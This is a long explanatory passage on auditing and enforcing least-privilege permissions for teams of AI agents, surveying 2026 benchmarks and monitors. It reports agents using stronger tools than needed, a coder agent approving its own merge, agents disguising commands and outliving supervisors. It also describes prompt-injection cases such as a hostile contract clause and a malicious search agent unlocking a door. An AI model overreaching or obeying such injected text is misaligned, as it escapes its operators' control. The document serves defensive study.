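
| Connector | Methods allowed by the requested permissions | Methods allowed by the minimal permissions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
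| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google file storage | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

As of December 2025, ChatGPT's Gmail and calendar connectors were advertised only for reading, but their permissions also covered changing and deleting emails and events. The companies may have changed the connectors since.

A minimal permission set is minimal only for the plan given to the solver, as in Zhou and Zhang's example of the report-writing assistant. An auditor should therefore write the planned calls from the role's description instead of asking the agent for them. The auditor should also compute the set from scratch each time, because when MiniScope extends an earlier grant, it keeps all the old permissions and searches for the smallest addition, so any existing excess remains.

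During use, MiniScope prompts the user to approve new permissions, but this may not catch many bad plans. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Zhu and colleagues leave multi-agent systems to future work. An auditor could run the calculation separately for each agent, but the result would not include effective reach.

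Some tasks have no single minimal set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) looks for tasks with two or more different sufficient grants, none of which can be reduced and still be sufficient. On Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks fit this description. On Google's services the rate was 3.2% to 4.0%, and the paper attributes the lower rate to Google's narrower scopes.

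One of the Google tasks is to read the description of a project in BigQuery, a database service. Either of two scopes is enough. The `bigquery` scope allows 286 methods across 10 services, including methods that change BigQuery data. The read-only scope for Google's whole cloud platform allows 565 methods across 27 services. A solver that minimizes the number of methods would choose the `bigquery` scope. If the agent's role is only to read, the designers may prefer the read-only scope, although it lets the agent read from many services unrelated to its work. A calculation can settle this only if the designers specify which excess is worse.

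### Having a model write the policy

Language models can also draft a policy from a description of the work, which saves effort when an organisation has many agents. A good policy is sufficient, meaning it contains every permission the task needs (D \ P is empty), and tight, meaning it contains no others (P \ D is empty).

In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can meet both conditions. Their benchmark, AuthBench (separate from Zhang and colleagues' AuthorizationBench), has 120 realistic command-line tasks. The model receives the task and its environment, and writes a policy that specifies which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task. Programs check whether an agent working under the model's policy can finish the task, and whether an attack on it succeeds.

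Leading models often made both kinds of error in the same policy, leaving out files the task needed while granting access to unused or sensitive ones. Telling such a model to be more generous or more cautious would therefore reduce one error and increase the other. Counting permissions can also miss these errors. If a model let the release team's reviewer read code, approve merges and deploy, the reviewer would have the same number of permissions as its role needs, but one would be excess and another would be missing.

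More reasoning made each model more consistent in its own type of mistake instead of correcting it. Some models settled on broad policies that exposed sensitive files, and others on tight policies that failed easily. Yan and colleagues think the task is difficult because the model has to find every necessary permission and reject every unnecessary one in a single attempt.

One method splits the choice of permissions into two steps. The model first works through the task step by step and lists everything it might need. It then checks whether the task requires each entry and how sensitive that entry is. This improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to be too restrictive, and it reduced successful attacks for every model tested. A human auditor could follow the same order, first listing everything a role might involve and then requiring a reason for each entry.

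The policy software can also accept a policy that makes wrong decisions. *Reparo* (2026) had models write access policies for 228 software repositories, then used error messages from a checking program to repair them. The software accepted nearly every repaired policy, but the policies agreed less often with the reference decisions when a decision combined several conditions. Separation of duties combines conditions in this way, since whether the reviewer may approve a merge depends on its role and on who wrote the change. A model's draft should therefore go through the same matrix tests as any other policy, with a D written by someone other than the model.

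### Learning a role from logs

An operator who has run a trial version of a team can check which permissions the agents used. Role mining, which is older than AI agents, applies a similar idea to employees. Companies that adopted role-based access control often had thousands of employees with permissions but no written roles. Role mining searches the table of who holds which permissions for sets that many employees share, and proposes each set as a role.

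Role mining describes the permissions people have, which may not be those they should have. If only one of twenty coders could approve merges, that coder would stand out, but if all twenty had inherited the permission, it would look like a normal part of the job. The release team has only one agent in each role, so mining its permission table would return the existing permissions, including all six excess ones.

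Mining the logs instead removes unused permissions, but it can also keep the wrong ones. In the first release described earlier, the orchestrator only read code, the coder approved its own merge, the deployer did its job and the reviewer did nothing. If the operators grant each agent exactly what it used in that release, the excess permissions fall from six to one, but the missing permissions rise from one to three because the reviewer now has none. The remaining excess permission is the coder's permission to approve merges, so the coder can keep approving its own work and the reviewer cannot review it.

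A larger number of runs helps with rare actions, though less than one might expect. Suppose an agent never used a permission in 100 independent runs, and let p be the share of runs that need it. The highest value of p that is still compatible with this at the 95% level satisfies

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.03. A permission that never appears in 100 runs may therefore still be necessary in up to about 3% of them. To bring this limit down to 0.1%, the operator would need about 3,000 runs without a use.

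For example, if the release team had to restore a previous version in 2% of releases, there would be a 13% chance (0.98^100) of not seeing this in 100 runs. If the team needed five such actions, each independently required in 2% of releases, the chance of missing at least one would be about 51%. Runs are also often not independent of each other. A hundred runs from one week in May would not include the end-of-year accounts, so a team relying on those runs would miss any permissions that only the accounts require.

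A refused request in the log may mean that an agent lacks a permission it needs, or that it attempted another role's work, as one agent did in EntCollabBench. *The Agent Access Model* describes the internet company Cloudflare's design for controlling agents. Recorded activity can show that a task's permissions are too broad or too narrow, and the software then proposes a change for review. An approved change applies only to future tasks, so an agent can't widen its permissions in the middle of a job.

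### Finding out which tools an agent has

Logs are more reliable for establishing P than for establishing D. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses logs and source code to identify which tools an agent has, and leaves the question of which tools it should have for a later stage. The audit takes place before deployment. A program reads the agent's code, starting from its main file and following every reference to other files, and lists possible tools. This list may be incomplete or contain tools that don't work.

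For each tool, a language model then writes a request designed to make the agent use it, and the agent carries out the request in a controlled environment. The audit counts a tool as real only if the run's record shows the agent calling it. The model also suggests tools that the code search may have missed, which are tested the same way. Finally, the audit writes a new description of each tool from its observed behaviour and labels the tool high-risk if it changes anything outside the agent.

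Betser and colleagues tested this audit on 500 agents, each with a random selection from a pool of 20 tools. The audit found 99.7% of the tools and reported none that didn't exist. It also made no mistakes on six agents built by other people. When they left out the test runs, or had a language model judge whether a tool was real, the audit missed many more tools and reported more that didn't exist. These results support trying each permission instead of reading a list.

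In one attack, a tool's description contains hidden instructions that make an agent call other tools. Replacing the descriptions during the audit also stopped this attack from succeeding against the agents in the test.

The result applies only to tool lists, not to what the tools can do. A single successful call shows that a tool exists and what it did once, but the same tool might delete a file if given a different input. The call also doesn't show how much the tool's credential allows. An auditor of the release team could use such a program to list the tools but would still need the 24 tests.

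### Agents that use stronger tools than they need

Logs can also make a role's needs look larger than they are, because they record what the agent chose to do, and an agent with two suitable tools may choose the more powerful one. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark for measuring how often this happens.

Each of its 544 scenarios gives the agent a task and six simulated tools. Three are ordinary and three have more power than necessary, but any of the six can complete the task. Two language models checked this for every tool, and then people reviewed the scenarios. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reuses the scenarios to test the effect of labels, and describes one from a human resources department. The ordinary tools change an employee's record through the normal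 process, with its checks and notifications. The stronger tools make the same change in other ways, such as writing directly to the employee database.

To see how agents react to setbacks, the benchmark makes calls to the ordinary tools fail with temporary problems unrelated to permissions, such as connection errors. The agent can try again or use another ordinary tool. It fails the scenario if it uses a stronger tool within five turns while an ordinary one remains untried.

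Yang, Bu and colleagues publish overall rates for some of the eleven models and separate rates for five kinds of excess. For the other models, the overall rates below are calculated from the separate rates and the number of scenarios of each kind. "Authority" means using administrator rights where a normal user's would be enough, and "scope" means affecting more people or systems than the task requires.

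| Model | All scenarios | Authority | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 83.5% | 37.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 72.7% | 28.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% | 51.8% | 24.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | 49.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 42.4% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 37.4% | 22.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% | 27.3% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 27.3% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 14.4% | 2.0% |
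| GLM-5 | 8.6% | 12.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% | 3.6% | 1.0% |

About nine in ten of GPT-5.2's unnecessary uses of a stronger tool came after an ordinary tool had failed. It chose the stronger tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after one failure in 13, and after two failures in 35. Logs from a week with network problems may therefore show an agent using powerful permissions that it wouldn't use in a normal week.

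Like the earlier benchmarks, this one is built to provoke overreach, so its rates don't carry over to ordinary work. The models are also no longer the newest, and the best of them rarely overreached. But Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the same weakness in *FORTIS*, where models routinely exceed the limits of their skills, the layer between a user's request and the steps that carry it out.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce unnecessary privilege. After one such training method, Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of unnecessary privilege rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% with almost no loss on three general tests. Instructions to prefer weaker tools helped less once the ordinary tools began to fail. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege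 Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), such a prompt lowered another model's rate on ToolPrivBench only from 45.2% to 41.2%.

An auditor can mistake the permissions an agent uses for the ones it needs. Suppose the release team's deployer has one tool that updates a single service and another that can change anything on the server. If the deployer switches to the broader tool after a connection error, a policy based on the log will include both. If it always starts with the broader tool, the narrower one will look unused, and an operator who removes unused permissions will remove the safer tool.

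A better test of need is to withhold the stronger permission in a trial environment and see whether the agent can still finish its tasks. If it can, the role doesn't need the permission for those tasks, even if the log shows the agent using it. If it can't, the agent may have failed for another reason, so the auditor should check whether the tasks are possible without the permission, for example by having a person do them.

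### Official guidance

Governments have begun to recommend narrow permissions for agents. On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). It is these countries' first joint cybersecurity guidance specifically on AI agents, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

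*Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption* (2026) reports that the agencies recommend never giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. According to a passage quoted in a TinyFish newsletter, until security practices and evaluation methods mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" when planning.

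OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, includes identity and privilege abuse in its 2026 list for agents. Auth0, which sells software for managing identities and access, draws on that list in *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks*. The guide starts with tools that have too many privileges, and one of its examples is an agent that summarises emails but can also delete and send them. Betser and colleagues connect their work to two other OWASP entries, on tool misuse and on "excessive agency", which covers agents with unnecessary permissions.

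The government advice is stricter than the audit in one respect, because it limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. After the corrections, the release team's deployer has exactly the permissions its role requires, and all 24 tests give the right result. But the role includes reading the running service's secrets and deploying code, which are risky and sensitive tasks. An organisation that follows the guidance would have to change the role, perhaps by having the agent prepare each deployment and a person carry it out.

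## Checking roles and permissions while agents run

The 24 tests describe the release team on the day the auditor runs them. Later, someone may add a tool or widen a credential, which enlarges P. The orchestrator may give the reviewer a bug to fix, which changes D but not P. Or the coder's plan may fail, and its next plan may need permissions that nobody considered. An auditor can repeat the audit whenever settings change, but assignments and plans change within a single run, so software has to check them while the agents work.

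An approval can also stay valid after the thing approved has changed. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examines 17 published security advisories about products that caused lasting effects beyond what an approval or an operator's policy covered. In five, the approval stayed valid after a change to a script, file path, configuration entry or policy. For example, an agent could run a script that had changed since the user approved it. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, and the product did more than the approval covered. The selection rules exclude several other kinds of fault, so 5 in 17 isn't an estimate of how often approvals outlast such changes.

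An auditor can test for stale approvals. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026), a study of long-lived agents, keeps the stored approvals fixed, changes one attribute of an action at a time, and records which variants the agent program still accepts. It then repeats the test across runs to see how long an approval lasts. If an operator had approved one deployment to a test server, the release team's auditor would try deploying to another server, then to the original one again in a later session.

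Withdrawing a permission helps only if the authorisation check can stop an action. In *ResidualAuth* (2026), a Qwen model attempted eight unauthorised actions in 128 episodes when the check was advisory, and all eight took effect. In a separate 128 episodes, the check could refuse actions. The model's judgement was no better, as it again attempted eight unauthorised actions, but none took effect.

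Software can continuously check each action against the current assignment, each permission grant against the grant it came from, the path each request took to reach a tool, and each message against the sender's role. All of these checks depend on knowing which agent is acting.

### Who asked, who delegated and who acted

Each agent therefore needs its own identity and credentials. Zhou and Zhang separate two things that a credential may have to establish: who is acting on whose behalf, and how much authority that party has passed on. A log needs both. Here is an invented record of one deployment by the release team:

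| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requested by | Release manager |
| Delegated by | Orchestrator |
| Carried out by | Deployer |
| Assignment | Deploy the approved change to the production server |
| Action and decision | Deploy, allowed |

If the log contained only the third field and the action, a deployment that the coder talked the deployer into would look the same as one the release manager wanted. The service couldn't reliably fill in even the third field if all four agents shared a key.

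Existing standards supply part of this record. With OAuth's token exchange extension, a token can list the chain of parties acting for one another. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording the chain doesn't reduce anyone's authority, because the standard doesn't require the infrastructure to compute a narrower grant of permissions at each handover. A log could therefore list the orchestrator and deployer correctly even if the deployer had all of the orchestrator's permissions.

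The assignment is harder to record because, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes, delegation between agents is often implicit in their instructions or session. *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026) describes a system that separates conversation from work. An agent can ask another a question through a read-only message, but to give it work, the agent must use a handoff service. The service checks that the caller is allowed to create work and ties accepted work to the chosen recipient. The work becomes a task with a permanent identifier, an assignment and any approval it needs. If the release team used this system, an auditor could look up the assignment behind each deployment instead of searching the agents' conversation.

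A name in a log is only as reliable as the proof of identity behind it. Most services accept a "bearer" token from anyone who presents it, so the agent at PocketOS could use a token it had found in a file. One of the credentials tested in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) works only with a signature from a private key that the rightful holder keeps. The paper's implementation refused a stolen token presented without the key. This protection would fail if the key were in the same file as the token.

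The log also has to come from software outside the agent, because METR found agents that had disguised their commands. The names in it must be correct, unlike those in AutoGen's mislabelled chat histories. Kanchi used hash-chained logs, in which each entry depends on a digest of the previous one, so anyone who checks the chain can detect a later alteration.

### Permissions that only narrow

When agents have separate identities, software can limit the permissions one agent passes to another. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) represents delegations as a graph that changes while the system runs, and uses the graph's current state to decide each request. A delegation can cover only some of the delegator's actions and resources, apply only under certain conditions, and limit how many more times the recipient may pass it on.

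Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, built a reference monitor on this principle and tested it. In their example, a user asks an orchestrator to summarise a confidential contract, and the orchestrator hands the formatting to another agent. A hostile clause in the contract tells the reader to send its contents to an outside web address. DelegateGuard represents each agent's authority as a grant with seven parts:

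G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

The grant records the holder (h), the purpose (p), the labels of the data the holder may handle (L), the permitted operations (O), the permitted destinations (S), the number of further handovers allowed (d), and whether someone has revoked the grant (r).

When the orchestrator delegates, the monitor creates a new grant only if its purpose falls within the old grant's purpose, its labels, operations and destinations are subsets of the old grant's, and its d is smaller. The orchestrator in the example may read, transform, transmit and delegate, and may send results to the user or to internal storage. The formatting agent may only transform and transmit, and may send results only to the user. When it tries to contact the outside address, the monitor checks the request against the grant and blocks it.

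Revoking a grant also disables every grant derived from it. This matters when a subagent wakes up after someone has cancelled the job, as in Reid and colleagues' case of subagents that outlive their supervisor. If several jobs share an agent, though, revoking one job's grant can cut off the agent while other jobs still need it. Zhou and Zhang describe another design, VERA, in which a shared agent stays accessible while at least one independent chain of authorisation to it remains valid.

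Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the DelegateGuard monitor in five office workflows, such as sorting email and reviewing code. In one experiment, agents built on Qwen2.5-7B exchanged messages over several turns and could revise a plan after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in 9 with it. With the monitor, the agents also completed all 45 harmless runs. The monitor stopped every attack except the nine on code review, where the agent is supposed to post a comment that outsiders can read.

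Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this type could have prevented such leaks. The monitor checks the sender, purpose, labels, operation and destination but not the text, so if it permits a harmless comment, it must also permit one containing a secret. A different monitor, which searched outgoing text for the secret, stopped every leak in a related test but also blocked four of the five legitimate transmissions.

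A simple list of allowed destinations leaked exactly as often as DelegateGuard in that test. In ten other cases, DelegateGuard's narrowing grants blocked every action, while the list allowed them all. In five of these, the user had cancelled the job before the agent acted, and in the other five, the agent tried to send the wrong data to an allowed destination. An operator whose agents run only short jobs with one type of data may therefore gain little from DelegateGuard.

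The first grant comes from a trusted program called the adapter, which uses templates for each workflow. When the adapter added one outside destination for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded because the monitor enforced the wrong policy.

As in other schemes in which authority can only narrow, the release team's orchestrator would need permission to deploy so that it could pass that permission to the deployer. If the adapter instead issued the deployer's grant directly, the orchestrator couldn't deploy anything itself. But revoking the orchestrator's grant would no longer disable the deployer's, so the operators would have to revoke both.

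### Permissions taken from the user's task

DelegateGuard narrows authority by purpose and destination, but neither it nor ordinary OAuth scopes check amounts. Under OAuth, a user who wants an agent to pay Bob $100 has to give it permission to make transfers of any amount. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, in which the user's written task authorises exactly the calls needed to carry it out.

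Suppose the task is to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance exceeds $1,000. PAuth handles it in these steps:

1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't change it, and the agent's software sends it to both banks.
2. A language model at each bank translates the text into a short program. The model sees the task and the list of tools, but no web pages or other text that might contain an attack.
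3. Ordinary software extracts from the program only what determines each call the bank expects. Sharma and colleagues call this a slice. Chase's slice requires a balance above $1,000, the card account as recipient, and an amount equal to the balance divided by four.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in an "envelope", a signed record of the value and how it was produced.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, computes 1,200 / 4 = 300, and makes the payment.

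If the agent requests $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user whether to allow that payment. Even an attacker who fully controls the agent can't forge the balance or change the calculation.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in areas such as banking, travel and shopping. They also added 634 calls that changed an amount, used an unrelated tool or skipped a condition, and PAuth stopped all of them. With the original wording, PAuth let the agent finish 71 tasks without asking the user, but the other 29 led to a prompt. After the researchers rewrote the vague tasks, the agent finished all 100 without a prompt. One original task said to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels", and the rewritten version gave her name, her email address and two channels.

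"Stopped" here means PAuth prompted the user, so the protection still depends on the user's answer. Users tend to approve permission prompts, although a question about one odd payment is easier to judge than a long series of routine ones. PAuth also relies on the user to read each task carefully before signing it. If the agent fills in missing details from an attacker's message, the user has to notice the mistake then.

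PAuth could require the reviewer's approval before the release team deploys a change. If the signed task included this condition, the deployment server's slice would require a signed record of the approval. But the published rules specify a tool, its inputs and the conditions for using it, and can't specify which agent is calling. The coder could therefore make the deployment call itself if it had the record. PAuth is also poorly suited to the coder's own work. It treats model-written text as a value no server can predict, so a request to write new code would always prompt the user.

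### Whether permissions can follow individual tasks

Kanchi argues that least privilege for each task is "not achievable at scale", because assignments can change hourly and no organisation rewrites its access policies for every ticket. DelegateGuard and PAuth attempt what Kanchi considers impractical.

Part of the disagreement is about where the limit is enforced. DelegateGuard doesn't rewrite the permissions at the underlying service, and PAuth can also run in a proxy that holds ordinary OAuth tokens. Both compare each action with a record of the current task. Kanchi's own monitor does much the same, so all three in effect make P follow the assignment.

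| System | Source of the assignment | What has to be right | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanchi's monitor | A record of who owns each resource | The record | No model calls |
| DelegateGuard | A template for the workflow | The template, the data labels, and the routing of every action through the monitor | About 1 to 2 microseconds per check |
| PAuth | The signed text of the task | The translation, each server's own data, and the user's reading of the task | $0.002 to $0.038 per task, which each server pays separately |

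Computing cost is unlikely to be the deciding factor. A company with 10,000 tasks a day and five servers would pay $1,900 a day at PAuth's highest figure (10,000 × 5 × $0.038) and $100 at its lowest. DelegateGuard's checks cost almost nothing, and it processed 517,401 real emails without an error. But that test is weak evidence of how it would perform in large organisations, because the researchers supplied the labels and used the same two destinations for every message.

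The difficult part is recording what an agent was assigned to do. DelegateGuard needs a template for each type of work, which suits a process that repeats every day but not an orchestrator that creates new subtasks while it runs. PAuth uses the user's own words instead of a template, but 29 of 100 ordinary requests were not precise enough. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* likewise identifies the unsolved problem as connecting a natural-language task, a chain of agents' decisions and a final action in a form that software can enforce.

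Kanchi offers no experiment on scale, and neither opposing system has been tried in a working organisation. The evidence supports a narrower claim than either side makes, which is that software can enforce permissions task by task for repetitive or precisely worded work, if someone can supply a trustworthy description of each task. For the release team, that would work far better for deployments than for programming.

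### Checking the path a request took

Another approach is to look for suspicious routes, which doesn't require a description of each task. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, SEAgent. While the agents handle a request, SEAgent builds a graph of the users, agents, tools and databases involved, with an arrow for each message, tool call or result. It checks the graph against its rules before a tool runs.

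The rules refer to labels instead of individual names. A tool's labels cover whether it acts locally, on outside systems or on physical objects; whether it reads, writes or executes; how sensitive the action is; and how private and trustworthy its results are. Agents are labeled as trusted or, if nobody has verified them, "unfiltered". A language model proposes the labels and a person corrects them. One rule blocks any path that starts at an unfiltered agent and ends at a tool of more than low sensitivity, whatever lies in between.

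Ji and colleagues demonstrate the rule on a home assistant system. A user installs a third-party web search agent that has hidden instructions to get the front door unlocked before every search. The search agent has no access to the lock, so it messages all the other agents, and the smart lock agent obeys, which makes it a confused deputy. SEAgent detects the path from the unverified search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool, and blocks the last step. The same attack can start when a trusted search agent reads hostile text on a web page, and a separate rule about untrusted outside content covers that case.

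On AgentDojo, a standard set of tests with hostile text in tool results, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. No attacks succeeded against SEAgent on a second set of tests either, which included poisoned databases. These tests involve one agent. For attacks between agents, Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark and relied on case studies like the smart lock.

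The researchers ran SEAgent on 60 travel and mortgage tasks for teams of nine and five agents, but switched off its labels and rules because the simulated tools had no real data behind them. SEAgent completed 74.24% of the travel goals, compared with 71.97% for an unprotected team, and 63.11% of the mortgage goals, compared with 52.46%. These results reflect how SEAgent manages memory, and don't show how often its rules would block legitimate work between agents.

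SEAgent also assumes that agents exceed their authority only when hostile input prompts them to, but Kanchi's agents and those of Zhang and colleagues exceeded theirs without any attack. If every agent in the release team is trusted and no outside text is involved, SEAgent would let the coder approve its own merge, because none of the published rules match that action and SEAgent allows any action that no rule matches.

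The operators could add a rule against it. Blocking a direct path from the coder to the approval tool would stop self-approval, but blocking every path between them would also stop all reviews, because the reviewer acts on the coder's code. A graph of influence alone doesn't show whether a reviewer obeys the coder or examines the coder's work.

SEAgent's exceptions can become outdated too. When a rule requires SEAgent to ask the user, the user can choose to always allow the same pattern, which creates a permanent new rule. Somebody has to review those rules when roles change.

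### Checking messages against a role

Access checks miss work that passes between agents only as text, such as the program that ChatDev's reviewer wrote in its comment. *ATC* (Maliha, Pramanik and Jha, 2026) addresses this problem with Agent Trajectory Control, which checks each message against its sender's role before other agents see it. The paper defines role drift as any single message that breaches the role, though the term usually means a gradual change over a long interaction.

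The method turns each message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the message does. From role descriptions and example messages, it also builds a subspace for each role, which is the set of vectors that fit that role. It then calculates four terms:

- **Deviation** (D_out) is the squared length of the part of the message's vector that lies outside the sender's own role subspace.
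- **Leakage** (D_leak) is the squared length of the part that lies in the space of the other agents' roles.
- **Language** (D_ling) adds up the confidence with which a classifier detects types of statement that the role may not make, such as delegating work.
- **Logic** (D_logic) counts prohibited behaviours that are present and required ones that are absent.

The drift score is a weighted sum:

E = αD_out + βD_leak + γD_ling + δD_logic

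In a pilot study, the weights were 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.75. Messages that had drifted, according to a fixed rubric, had average values of 0.57, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.31, which gives

E = 0.57 + 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.31 = 1.47

For messages that fitted their roles, the same calculation gives 0.18 + 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.07 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.36.

Deviation and leakage were strongly correlated (0.76), which Maliha and colleagues interpret as agents moving towards another role and not just away from their own. Some of this correlation may come from how the two measures are defined. The space of "other roles" combines the subspaces of every other agent, so in a large team, there are few ways for a message to deviate from its agent's role without counting as leakage.

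When a message needs correcting, the software calculates the nearest vector that fits the sender's role and avoids other roles. A language model rewrites the message to bring it closer to that vector, and the software scores it again. Unlike the method of Yang, Li and colleagues for ChatDev and MetaGPT, this process doesn't need access to the internals of the model that wrote the message.

The hardest test used tasks from EntCollabBench, the simulated company, with twelve agents built on models from at least five families. The strongest alternative was a fixed workflow that sets the order in which agents communicate.

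| Method | Tasks completed | Messages consistent with the role | Average drift score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompts only | 59.2% | 67.4% | 0.41 |
| Fixed workflow | 66.8% | 78.2% | 0.29 |
| Agent Trajectory Control | 76.4% | 93.5% | 0.11 |

The lower drift score is weak evidence because the method rewrites messages to bring their roles closer to the same targets used to calculate the score. The scores in this table also aren't directly comparable with the pilot's. With role prompts only, about a third of the messages were inconsistent, yet the average score was 0.41, close to the pilot's figure for messages with no drift.

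The consistency figures come from an automated judge with a fixed rubric, and Maliha and colleagues acknowledge that it may be biased. The judge might give a higher score to a message rewritten to sound more like a reviewer's, even if the agent did no more reviewing. Task completion, the most independent of the three measures, rose by 9.6 percentage points over the fixed workflow. The overhead was moderate, as each episode took 32.4 seconds on average, compared with 28.5 for the fixed workflow, and used about 5% more text.

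For the release team, this method would probably score the reviewer's replacement program as leakage into the coder's role, and the rewritten comment would describe the fault instead. The log should keep both versions, since an auditor who saw only the corrected comment wouldn't know that the reviewer had drifted. The method doesn't affect permissions, though, and a reviewer that had read nothing could still post a short approval that fitted its role perfectly, unless its contract also required evidence of a review.

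### Replaying the same decision

When a team of agents with a new check does less harm, the check may have stopped some harmful actions, or the agents may have attempted fewer in those runs. Hagverdiyev separates these explanations with a method called paired replay. A model receives a task and reads text containing a hostile instruction. The software records the model's next request, resets the test environment, and submits the same request under each of several authorisation systems. Because the request is the same each time, any difference in the result comes from the authorisation system.

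Hagverdiyev wrote 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments, and ran five small models on each ten times. One condition used a broad token valid for any action. The other three limited the agent to the actions and resources the task needed. Of these, one relied on the token alone, one also required proof of who held the token, and one used a separate policy program.

The models chose 2,054 actions outside their tasks. Of these, 1,649 succeeded with the broad token, and none succeeded under any of the three limited conditions. The other 405 failed even with the broad token, for reasons such as tool errors. Without the replay, an evaluator might have credited the limits with stopping them. None of the limited conditions blocked a request that the task allowed.

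As Hagverdiyev says, a correctly working check should produce these zeros, because he wrote the limits for each task himself. The experiment doesn't address where such limits would come from in a real system. Results also didn't differ between the three limited conditions, since nobody in these scenarios stole a token. Limits on actions and resources also don't stop an agent from repeating an allowed action. In an earlier pilot, an agent made the same legitimate payment twice.

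An auditor could use this method after any change to a team's permissions. If the release team's log contains the coder's request to approve its own merge, the auditor can replay that request on a reset copy of the system, where it should succeed with the old permissions and fail with the repaired ones. The new log alone would not be enough to confirm the repair, because the coder might simply have stopped making such requests. Replaying many past requests would also reveal legitimate ones that the new permissions block by mistake. But these are only requests that agents have already made, so a new tool still needs its own tests before the agents start using it.
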